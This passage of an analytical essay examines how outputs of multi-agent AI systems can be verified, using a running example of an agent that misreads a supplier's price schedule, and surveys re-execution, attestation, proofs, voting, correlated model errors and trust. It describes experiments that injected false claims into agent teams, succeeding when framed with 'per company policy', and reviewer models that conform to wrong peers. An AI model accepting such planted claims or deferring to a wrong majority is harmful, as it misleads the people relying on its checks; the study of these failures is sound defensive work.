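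The 50-token check took less time than generating the full output only because it covered fewer tokens. Per token, it was slower than generation, at about 52 milliseconds against 41. Chong and colleagues cite Bitcoin mining as their model of verification that takes little computation, but a miner may compute trillions of hashes to find a solution that anyone can confirm with one, and replaying part of an output offers no comparable reduction in work.

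A validator might save more effort by giving the model the complete output as input and comparing each token with the one the model would have chosen at that point. Models process text they are given faster than they generate new text. Chong and colleagues note that providers often charge three to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

Checking only part of an output leaves room for tampering elsewhere. Suppose an output has k segments of equal size, of which f are altered, and each of q validators independently checks r segments at random. A single validator misses the alteration if all its segments come from the k − f sound ones, so the chance that at least one validator finds it is

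P(detect) = 1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 segments and two of them altered, five validators checking one segment each have a 41% chance of detecting the change. Ten validators have a 65% chance, or 88% if each checks two segments. Chong and colleagues confirmed the formula by simulation, though the simulation drew segments at random just as the formula assumes and could hardly have disagreed.

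In the last case, the ten validators regenerate 20 segments between them, which is as many as the output contains. If they had divided the segments without overlap, the same work would have been certain to find the alteration. Random sampling keeps each validator's share small and requires no coordination, but it doesn't reduce the total effort. It works best against an operator who replaces the whole model, since almost any segment would then differ. If someone changes one price in one segment, ten validators checking one segment each have only a 40% chance of finding the change.

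The method also rejects honest work if the hardware differs. When Chong and colleagues generated text on one type of Nvidia processor and validated it on another, verification failed because the two chips round numbers slightly differently. All parties therefore need identical equipment and software. They also need the model's weights and the full prompt. A company that rents a closed model doesn't have the weights. Validators of the Reader's work would have to see the supplier's contract, because it is part of the prompt.

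Chong and colleagues say that their method does not deal with hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. If the Reader misread the schedule, a second run would misread it in the same way, and the validators would confirm €4.80.

Trusted hardware avoids the second run. The processor isolates a program in protected memory, computes a hash of the software and model loaded there, and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If the software includes hashes of its input and output, the signed statement also ties the output to the model. The recipient checks the signature and compares the model's hash with the expected one, which takes very little time whatever the model's size. The operator needs suitable hardware, and the program runs somewhat slower. Some current data-centre AI processors offer this protection, so it is not limited to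 small models.

Attestation covers only the software the chip measured. Many agents are small programs that send their requests to a model on another company's computers. Attesting such a program shows that it ran, but not which model answered.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer relies on mathematics instead of the chip's signature. The vendor publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that identifies the weights without revealing them. After each run, the vendor computes a proof that the output follows from those weights and the given input. The customer can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights, which suits vendors that keep their models secret. The vendor does nearly all the work, because it has to translate billions of operations into a form that the proof system can handle.

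Chong and colleagues call such proofs computationally infeasible for language models, which seems too strong. The developers of zkLLM, a proof system that Chong and colleagues cite, reported in 2024 that they could prove a complete inference by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. This is far too slow for agents that exchange messages every few seconds, and the largest models would probably take much longer, but a €48,000 payment can often wait 15 minutes. The result is compatible with Xia and colleagues' remark about models of the same size, because proving that a model ran correctly once is much easier than proving that it will always behave as specified.

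Xia and colleagues list a less demanding option, the fraud proof. The operator publishes a result, and others accept it unless someone successfully challenges it within a set period, so most results need no proof. For a payment, however, the Payer would have to hold the money until the period ended, because a successful challenge might not recover money already paid.

They also describe verifiable computation as a way to prove that an agent's "reasoning and actions are correct". For a language model, "correct" can mean only that the computer carried out the model's calculations as specified, and in this case those calculations produced the wrong price.

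### Checking the authority

Xia and colleagues separate proof from permission in their formal model. One function takes a transaction and a proof and returns "accept" or "reject". Another, P(a, t, s), takes an agent a, a transaction t and the current state s, and returns "allow" or "deny". The state matters because permission can depend on what an agent has already spent or whether its key has expired. For example, a Payer with a monthly budget of €100,000 may send €48,000 on Monday, but then has no authority to send €60,000 on Tuesday.

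*Trust Without Trusting* gives an example of such a permission for a commerce agent that may place orders but has no access to administrative functions. The permission limits the value of each transaction, the rate of transactions and the hours in which the agent may act. It also requires a minimum trust score for the other party, has a compulsory expiry date, and forbids the agent to pass its authority on. If the system cannot find out whether the permission has been revoked, it refuses the action.

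An agent can hold a valid permission and still exceed it. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, argues that existing mechanisms establish identity and delegate authority but don't inherently provide cryptographic evidence that a particular request meets the policy in its context. The paper offers a proof of concept, based on zero-knowledge proofs, that would give the bank evidence that this €48,000 payment complied with the company's rules. An ordinary credential shows only that the Payer is the company's agent.

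If the company had a rule that the Payer may pay only the contract price for the quantity ordered, the payment to Northgate would have been unauthorised. But enforcing that rule would require reading the price schedule, so the check on authority would become a check on content. It would then take as much work as any other check on content and could fail in the same ways. Limits on amounts and suppliers are easy to enforce because they can be checked without understanding the contract.

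A person can also approve the exact action in advance. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* compares two requests to a coding agent. In one, the operator has already reviewed a patch and asks the agent to apply it unchanged. The system can store the patch's hash beforehand and refuse to sign anything else. In the other, the operator asks the agent to find and fix a bug. The fix doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to hash, and the operator can approve only the general task. Similarly, a manager can approve an exact payment, such as "€48,000 to Northgate", or only a general task, such as "buy the seals from the cheapest supplier". Exact approval protects the company if an agent changes the amount or the recipient, but not if the manager relied on the same wrong price.

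Giving an agent authority to assess outputs raises the same difficulty. Suppose the company appoints an Inspector agent and tells the Payer to accept price confirmations only from it. The Payer will then reject confirmations that come from anyone else, were altered, or were sent after the Inspector's permission expired. But if the Inspector searches the contract for "4.80" without reading the row, it will sign a false confirmation with a genuine key. The checks on its identity and permission will all pass, because they don't test whether its assessment is true.

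### Missed faults and false alarms

Any check can go wrong in two ways. A missed fault occurs when it accepts an output for which the tested claim is false, and a false alarm when it rejects one for which the claim is true. Let e be the share of outputs that are faulty, m the share of faults that the check misses, and a the share of sound outputs that it rejects. Among the outputs that pass, the share that are still faulty is

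em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − a))

Suppose the Reader gets 5% of prices wrong, and a check misses 20% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct prices. Of 1,000 prices, 50 are wrong, and the check catches 40 of them. It also rejects about 48 of the 950 correct ones. About 1.1% of the prices that pass are wrong, down from 5% before the check, but more than half of the rejected prices are correct.

If the company buys a better Reader that gets only 1% of prices wrong, the same check catches eight errors in 1,000 prices and raises about 50 false alarms, so only one alarm in seven points to a real error. The check is no worse than before, but staff who investigate alarms may well start to dismiss them.

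A stricter check usually misses fewer mistakes but stops more correct results. A rule to hold any price below €5 would have caught the mistake that the Researcher's market range let through, but it would also hold every real bargain below €5, and the system is meant to find bargains.

The better setting depends on how much missed errors and false alarms cost. Suppose a stricter check would catch 90% of errors instead of 80%, but reject 15% of correct prices instead of 5%. A missed error costs €8,000, and each alarm costs €100 to investigate. With the first Reader, the stricter check saves an average of €40 per price (0.05 × 0.10 × €8,000) and adds about €10 in investigation costs. With the better Reader, it saves only €8 and still adds about €10, so the company should keep the looser check.

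Both rates refer to the claim that the check tests. The signature check missed nothing when it accepted the Reader's record, because the signature was genuine and the check doesn't test whether the price is right. A developer can reduce missed faults by sampling more segments or writing more tests, but no improvement to a signature check will make it detect a wrong price. Checks on origin and execution remove some causes of wrong prices, such as tampering and swapped models, but adding more of them doesn't make the Reader's own misreadings less frequent.

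The table applies the methods to the Reader's record of €4.80 and the payment based on it. It assumes that the Reader made an honest mistake, that every method works as intended, and that the company's rules limit only amounts and suppliers. A dash means the method doesn't test the claim.

| Method | Content: €4.80 is the price for 10,000 seals | Origin: the record is the Reader's, unaltered | Execution: the stated model read the contract | Authority: the Payer may send €48,000 |
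|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the contract for "4.80" | Passes, but tests only whether the figure appears | – | – | – |
| Reading the row for 10,000 seals | Fails: the price is €6.40 | – | – | – |
| Multiplying the recorded price by the quantity | Passes, but tests only the arithmetic | – | – | – |
| Recalculating with a tested or proven price program | Fails, if the specification matches the contract | – | – | – |
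| Signature | – | Passes | – | – |
| Provenance record | Not tested, but can point to the row to read | Passes, if its entries are signed | States it without testing it | – |
| Re-running the model | – | Would reveal alterations in the parts checked, but not who sent the record | Passes for the parts checked | – |
| Trusted hardware | – | Would reveal alterations if the statement covers the output | Passes if the statement covers model, input and output | – |
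| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | – | Would reveal alterations, but not who sent the record | Passes | – |
| Checking the payment against the Payer's permission | – | – | – | Passes |

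## Agents checking agents

Checking the right row of Northgate's contract would have exposed the wrong price. In a system of agents, the checker is usually another language model, which either repeats the first agent's work or reviews it. This kind of check can reject an output, so it does verify something. If three Readers extract the price separately and all record €4.80, the company has verified that Readers of this kind find €4.80 in this contract. How strongly their agreement suggests that €4.80 is the right price depends on how likely they are to make the same mistake.

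### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose three agents choose between two answers, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If the agents always err together, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single agent.

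Real agents are likely to fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in half the cases the three answers amount to a single draw, perhaps because a confusing layout misleads all the agents or none of them, and that in the other half they are independent. The majority is then right

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.972 = 93.6%

of the time, which is half the improvement that independence would have brought. Adding voters hardly helps. Five agents would reach 99.1% if they were independent, but only 94.6% here, and no number of agents could exceed 95%, because the shared cases stay at 90%.

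Unanimity is even more misleading. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.001), or 99.9%, of the time, and wrong once in 730. Suppose instead that in half the cases the agents share a single draw, so they are all right or all wrong together, and in the other half they err independently. All three are then right in 81.45% of cases and wrong in 5.05%, so a unanimous answer is right only 94.2% of the time, and wrong about once in 17.

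A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best agent, even when errors are independent. If one agent is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94.4% of the time.

When a question has many possible answers, agents can all get it wrong and still disagree, which at least alerts someone to a problem. Three agents that independently mistype a long account number will almost never produce the same wrong number. But Northgate's schedule contains only two prices, so agents that choose the wrong row will all record €4.80.

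### How independent the errors are

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some had proposed making critical software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

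Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than would be expected if they failed independently, and in two of those cases eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Voting could still help, but an estimate of its reliability that assumed independent failures would have been too high.

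Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

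After allowing for accuracy and other features, models from the same developer agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Picking a reviewer from another developer therefore removes only a small part of the agreement. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even across developers.

These figures probably overstate how much the models share. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time. Some official answers are also wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the test behind the first leaderboard, contain errors. When two good models both give the true answer to a question whose official answer is wrong, they are counted as making the same error, which makes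 the most accurate models look more alike than they are. But Kim, Garg and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, a task with no multiple-choice answer key.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison slightly favors the single model, since a user learns which model is best only after marking the answers.

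At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the collective "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Agreement on a value

Research on distributed computing seems to offer a stronger guarantee than voting does. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how several computers can agree on one value when some of them may fail in any way, including by sending different messages to different recipients. Protocols that solve this problem are called Byzantine fault tolerant. They generally need at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones, so a group of four agents can tolerate one faulty agent.

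If the network may delay messages, n participants can tolerate f faulty ones only if n > 3f. An honest participant must be able to decide after hearing from n − f participants, because the f faulty ones may stay silent. Any two groups of n − f share at least n − 2f members, and up to f of these may be faulty and tell the two groups different things. The groups are sure to share an honest member only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f. Fewer participants are enough if they sign their messages and the network delivers them within a known time.

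The protocol guarantees that all honest participants decide on the same value and that, if they all start with the same value, such as €4.80, they decide on that one. In this theory a participant is faulty only if it departs from the protocol, so a Reader that misreads the schedule and then reports the same wrong figure to everyone still counts as honest.

A developer could count misreading a schedule as a fault, but f, the number of faulty agents the protocol tolerates, would then have to cover every agent that might misread it. Agents running on the same model could all misread it at once. Byzantine agreement can, however, stop a compromised agent from telling the Analyst that the price is €4.80 and the Payer that it is €6.40.

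### How errors spread

Agents that read one another's messages can turn one agent's mistake into everyone's. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this process like an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a particular false claim in round t. An agent that relies on the claim drops it with probability δ. An agent that doesn't may pick it up from any agent whose output it reads, with probability β for each one that holds it:

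sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product runs over the agents j that agent i reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on. For teams in which all agents read one another, the researchers estimated β at 0.37. At that value, an agent adopts the claim 37% of the time after hearing it from one colleague and 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³) after hearing it from three. The model gives the same 75% even if all three colleagues got the claim from the same source.

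While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

βρ(A) > δ

Here A is a table of which agents read which. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly repeated rounds of messages multiply exposure. For four agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 3. With the estimated values, βρ(A) is 1.11, much larger than δ, which is 0.025, so the claim spreads quickly.

In a one-way chain like the purchasing system, however, ρ(A) is zero because no agent's output returns to it. The criterion detects only errors that reinforce themselves, so it would give no warning even if a wrong price passed from the Reader to the Payer. Xie and colleagues describe it as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

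Researchers tested how errors spread in six software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the frameworks every agent did, including in teams with a reviewer. But the notice was plausible, and agents normally follow their instructions, so it isn't obvious that a good agent should have rejected it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how far a claim spreads once accepted than of how readily agents accept false claims.

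In a second experiment, the researchers injected false claims as ordinary messages. The claims rarely affected the final result when stated plainly. When the researchers added a phrase such as "per company policy", which is not evidence, the claims succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error planted there reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached fewer than 16%. A developer who can do only one careful check should therefore check the central agent's output. The researchers also argue that errors become harder to correct as work proceeds, but they measured how many rounds an error had contaminated before someone intervened. That number necessarily rises with delay, whether or not the error is harder to correct.

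### Blocking a claim before it spreads

*From Spark to Fire* proposes as a remedy a program that sits between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. The remaining claims are uncertain, and their treatment depends on the setting. In the strictest setting, the program looks all of them up in an outside knowledge base. In the middle setting, it looks up only those from influential agents, and in the fastest, it passes them on marked as unverified.

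On average, the final result was free of the injected claim in 89% of runs with the fastest setting, 93% with the middle one and 94% with the strictest. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, the figure was 32%. Some individual results were lower than these averages, including 58% for the fastest setting in one framework under one kind of attack. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens per usable result and the fastest used 21,000, so most of the protection came from the steps that used fewer tokens.

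The power to block was essential. With screening but no blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. But blocking can stop useful work. A rival guard the researchers tested kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of its runs produced a result that was both usable and free of the claim.

The program's weak point is its record of confirmed claims. If the false claim "Northgate charges €4.80 for this order" got into the record, the program would send back a later message with the correct price of €6.40. The program's best protection also depends on a reliable outside source. The researchers built their own knowledge base for the experiments, and a company would need one that included the terms of Northgate's contract.

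### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. The tasks included web research, financial analysis and software repair. The paper reports that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator limits the amplification to 4.4 times. Both figures are often cited in discussions of errors in teams of agents.

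The current version of the paper defines two measures. Task-level amplification compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Trace-level amplification measures how much extra computation results from coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs. Both 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures. The statement in the paper's introduction that individual mistakes "cascade to the final output" could confuse readers on this point.

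Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, so wrong results could not have become 17 times as common in teams. Independent teams failed 63.0% and orchestrated teams 53.7%, or 1.18 and 1.01 times the single-agent rate. The paper reports a task-level range of about 1.1 to 1.3. In its statistical analysis, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance. The independent teams' poor results are no evidence against voting, because a program joined their outputs together without comparing them.

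The study does suggest that review within a team can catch some mistakes. Factual errors fell by 22.7% on average in teams where an orchestrator or peers checked the work. With an orchestrator, agents omitted facts the team had already established at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Overlooking the quantity attached to Northgate's price is a similar mistake. But orchestrated teams completed no more tasks than single agents. They had the same token budget and took almost four times as many turns, so the work of coordinating may have offset the benefit of review.

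*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also found that adding roles helps only up to a point. On computer administration and programming tasks, GPT-5-mini did best in a team of five that included a tester and an approver, while a team of seven did worse. Each larger team also gained agents with other jobs, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from review.

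### Biased and compliant reviewers

Kim, Garg and colleagues studied a simple reviewer that answers each question itself and marks another model's answer correct if the two match. This reviewer accepts every mistake it shares with the other model. Suppose the reviewer is right on 90% of questions and a weaker model on 80%, and the weaker model fails wherever the reviewer does. When both are wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time. The reviewer then accepts the 80% of answers that are right and another 6% (0.6 × 10%) that are wrong, so the weaker model appears to be right 86% of the time.

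In one study, model judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underrated stronger models because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong. A reviewer that reads the work and its evidence may do better, since it can recognise a good argument for an answer it would not have found.

An agent that reads the work it is checking introduces other biases. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had models choose the better of two answers, then choose again with the order swapped. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. In a second test, two weaker models usually preferred an answer that the researchers had padded with repetition. Much better models have since replaced all three, but both tests are cheap to run, and a developer can use them on any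 reviewer before relying on it.

Reviewers may also give way to a majority. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) found that language models tend to conform to other agents' wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with peer histories showed how damaging deference can be when a trusted peer goes wrong.

Conformity is hard to detect from the agents' individual scores. Suppose three agents that are each right 90% of the time answer in turn, and the second and third each copy the first agent's answer half the time. Each agent is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is right only 91.8% of the time, compared with 97.2% if all three answered independently.

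### Finding the step that failed

A reviewer that knows a result is wrong may still be unable to find the cause. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the ability to find the cause on 693 logs of agents' work, averaging 7.6 steps each. In 443 of them, the agent had reached a plausible but wrong result. The paper defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would make the final result right. In the pump seals example, the Reader's step is responsible, because correcting the Reader's record and rerunning the later steps would lead to Harrow.

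The best of the 13 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the responsible step in 41.1% of the faulty logs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Mistakes in using tools were the hardest to locate. Five commercial models averaged 11.6% on these, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6%. Longer logs were also harder. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of logs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

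The researchers had selected difficult cases by removing every log on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed about both the verdict and the responsible step. This eliminated many easy cases, but also any in which all four models had made the same mistake. Even human annotators initially agreed on the step in only 77.9% of cases. Developers have since released much stronger models, so 41.1% is best read as the score of a good 2025 model on hard examples.

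### What makes review more reliable

Access to the source matters most. A reviewer that has not read the contract can judge only whether a price is plausible, and three such reviewers cannot replace one that has read it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that gains in reliability must come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, "not from consensus".

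Using different models should also help, but the benefit is uncertain. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 teams of mixed models on web research. With an orchestrator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. When agents debated as peers, mixed teams scored 2 points higher. But 12 of the 13 teams combined a strong and a weaker model from the same developer, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of adding an equally good reviewer from another developer. A company can get better evidence by running two candidate models on contracts whose prices it already knows and counting how often both make the same mistake.

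A reviewer should also reach its own answer before it sees anyone else's. Checking takes less work if the Reader names the row it used, but a reviewer that starts from that row may never look for another. If the reviewer instead finds the price on its own and compares rows afterwards, the Reader's choice can't influence the second reading.

Even an imperfect second reading can be worth buying. Suppose two Readers are each right 95% of the time, half the cases share one draw, and a person resolves any disagreement. If the contract offers only two possible prices, the chance that a wrong one passes is

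0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.25% = 2.6%

instead of 5% with a single Reader. If each wrong price costs €8,000, the second reading saves €190 per purchase on average. At €100 for the reading and another €5 or so for investigating disagreements, it pays for itself. But a company that assumed the Readers were independent would expect one wrong price in 400 purchases, when the true rate is one in 38.

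## Whether verification can replace trust

A second reading by an imperfect Reader can be worth paying for, but there are three arguments that a company can't eliminate the need to trust its agents by adding more checks. Every check relies on something unchecked, checking every output can cost more than it saves, and people have to use some outputs before anyone could know whether they are right.

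### Every check relies on something

The argument from regress is short:

1. Every check relies on something that nobody checks on that occasion.
2. Relying on something unchecked is trusting it.
3. So verification always involves trust and can't replace it.

Suppose a second Reader confirms the price of the pump seals, and an Inspector confirms the second Reader's work. The Inspector's verdict is also an output, and the company could have another agent check it. But the company has to pay for the seals eventually, and when it does, nobody will have checked the last verdict. This is true even if the company arranges the agents in a circle so that every agent has a checker.

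Human institutions have the same structure. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, Hurwicz describes courts that supervise legal guardians, some of whom waste their wards' assets. Watchdog groups and legislative task forces in turn try to improve the courts. He also notes a dispute over who should enforce a group's rules. Hobbes wanted an outside sovereign, while Ostrom, Walker and Gardner stress enforcement by the members themselves. Members may well enforce rules better, but someone among them still makes the last check.

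A person who checks alone also has to trust her own faculties. As Zagzebski argues in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, we test a belief against other beliefs and faculties, or against the same faculty on another occasion, and always have to assume that at least one faculty is reliable. A buyer who rereads Northgate's contract relies on her eyesight and on her memory of how many seals she needs.

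*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gave the best-known demonstration of premise 1. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the binary code that a computer runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use its existing binary to translate each new version of its source.

A binary made this way can contain information that its source lacks. Thompson's innocent example is a symbol, written `\v`, for the character with code number 11. A programmer who wants to add the symbol to the language first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new binary recognises `\v`, so the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every later binary gets it from the one before.

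Thompson used the same process to hide a back door. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the login program, the resulting binary accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations during compilation. He then needed only to compile this version once, install the binary and delete the alterations from the source. After that, the binary would reinsert them whenever anyone recompiled the compiler, and the login program would keep its back door "with no trace in source anywhere".

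Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code can protect people who run code they didn't write. An assembler or the microcode inside a processor could carry the same kind of attack, and the attack is harder to detect at lower levels. In the purchasing system, someone could read the Payer's instructions and program, find no faults, and still know nothing about the model or the software beneath them. V and colleagues see a similar danger between agents. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which agents write software together, each agent builds on the previous one's output with little checking of what it means.

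Thompson's warning is broader than his example supports. Reading the source cannot reveal the fault, because the fault isn't there, but a different check can. David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation describes one, called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If compilation is repeatable and the suspect binary is unaltered, the second round should reproduce that binary bit for bit, so a mismatch points to a hidden alteration.

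This test relies on the unrelated compiler, so premise 1 still holds. A regress of checks always ends in an assumption, but some assumptions are far safer than others. Here the tester only has to assume that the two compilers don't contain matching back doors, which is a much weaker assumption than that either of them is clean.

The company can also limit the damage without finding the fault. Thompson suggests in his subtitle that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more. Coffee (2004) drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Reflections on Thompson's Reflections*, that important systems are fundamentally untrustworthy and so need independent limits on what they can do. The bank's refusal of transfers above €60,000 is such a limit, and it holds even if the Payer has a back door. The company then relies on the bank's software, which has a simpler job.

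Premise 2 is too strong if trust requires an expectation about the source. A company that has never thought about its compilers accepts their output by default, without any such expectation. Limiting the argument to checks that a company has good reason to rely on would repair it, because a good reason to rely on an unchecked part is an expectation about that part. Another option is to widen the meaning of trust. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic kind of trust that comes before justified belief and extends to faculties and objects as well as people. Premise 2 holds in that sense, but trust becomes so common that the conclusion gives a developer no guidance.

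### Trust in a checker or in the agents

A more serious objection to the regress argument is that even if every check relies on something, it need not rely on one of the agents whose work is in question. For example, to accept the agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people had to trust the core of the proof checker Lean, the computers it ran on, and the comparison that confirmed Lean had checked the right theorem, but they didn't have to trust the agents. The core is a fairly small program, and other programmers have written independent checkers that can examine the same proofs.

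Before such programs existed, mathematicians had to rely on one another. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen write in *The role of testimony in mathematics* that many mathematicians won't use a result in their own proofs until they have checked it themselves or several experts say they have checked it. Each additional expert makes it less likely that a substantial error remains, but errors still get through. Greiffenhagen cites a 1935 survey that listed 500 published mistakes by 330 mathematicians. A small proof checker moves trust from many people, whose care varies, to one program that anyone can study, though it doesn't remove the need for trust.

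I think the objection succeeds. The regress argument proves that some trust is unavoidable, but not that agents that work together must trust one another. To do without trust between its agents, however, a company needs a claim that a small checker can settle.

*Trust Without Trusting* tries to extend the method from mathematics to commerce. Its example is a consortium whose members distrust one another and want to know whether the agreed admission rules are the ones being applied. The protocol combines five conditions on the parties that rely on the rules: a minimum number of parties, a minimum number of independent clusters, a waiting period, a limit on any one party's share, and a limit on any one cluster's share. Someone has to measure whether these conditions hold, and that person could become a new authority whom everyone must trust. The paper calls this the oracle problem and solves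 it by making the measurement a fixed calculation on published records, which any member can repeat.

Repeating the calculation removes the need to trust whoever did it first, but it can't make the records true or complete. The protocol uses the pattern of parties' endorsements to judge whether they are independent. Colluding parties could pass this test if their endorsements looked independent, and every member who repeated the calculation would get the same wrong answer. Likewise, anyone using the purchasing system can multiply 10,000 by €4.80 and get €48,000, but that doesn't show that either input is correct. The protocol's registry also still belongs to one organisation, the company of the paper's author.

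When no small program can settle a claim, another expert usually checks it. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layman who can't assess the evidence for a claim may still have good reason to believe that an expert has assessed it. He can check that expert by asking a second one, but he is still relying on experts and has, in Hardwig's words, "only extended and refined this reliance."

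Hardwig adds that a chain of authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. The chain behind the €48,000 payment met this condition because the Reader had the contract. But the Reader misread it, so the chain also needed its last member to be competent.

In a later paper (1991), Hardwig concluded that scientists have to trust their colleagues' characters as well as their competence. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) points out that this conclusion isn't supported by Hardwig's principle that if A knows that B knows something, then A knows it too. Nobody can know something false, so A can infer that it is true from A's knowledge about B, and trust has no obvious part in that inference. On Kappel's reading, trust matters when A lacks sufficient evidence that B is reliable. Other philosophers, including Adler and Goldman, think that scientists have more evidence about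 their colleagues than Hardwig allowed.

This dispute matters less on the narrower definition of trust as a kind of unchecked acceptance. A Payer with good evidence about the Reader can still trust it, and has better grounds for doing so. Kappel's own conditions are more useful. He holds that trust can give someone knowledge only if the source is trustworthy, the way of choosing sources tends to pick out trustworthy ones, and the trusting party would respond to signs that something is wrong. The surrounding system can choose the source for the trusting party. For example, a developer can test ten Readers and connect the best one to the Payer, but the Payer must still react if someone reports that the Reader has started to misread schedules.

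Hardwig's argument applies to agents that lack the access or ability to check what they receive. A Payer that can open and read Northgate's contract has both, so it needs a different reason to leave the price unchecked.

### When a check costs more than it saves

Hardwig's main example is as much about the time research takes as about expertise. In 1983, 99 physicists published a measurement of how often certain short-lived particles appear. They spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment, and perhaps another 50 collecting the data. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years. No member could have repeated it alone, and there would have been little benefit in trying.

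According to the argument from cost, a company that checks every output would do better to leave some unchecked. The argument assumes that checks cost something, that a check is worth no more than the loss it prevents, and that some agents are so reliable that checking their outputs costs more than it saves.

Let p be the probability that an output is right, d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss that catching the error averts, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With one, the company pays c and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so its expected cost is

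c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

The check pays when this is less than (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

(1 − p) · d · L > c

Suppose a wrong price on a routine order costs the company €500, and a €5 check catches 80% of errors. If p is the probability that a Reader gets the price right, the check is worth its cost when (1 − p) × 0.8 × €500 is more than €5, which means p must be below 98.75%. If checks caught every error, the company would need to see 78 checked outputs without a mistake to expect that reliability from a Reader, and 238 to be 95% sure of it.

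False alarms lower the threshold. If the check wrongly rejects a share a of correct outputs, and each false alarm costs k in delay and investigation, the condition becomes

(1 − p) · d · L > c + p · a · k

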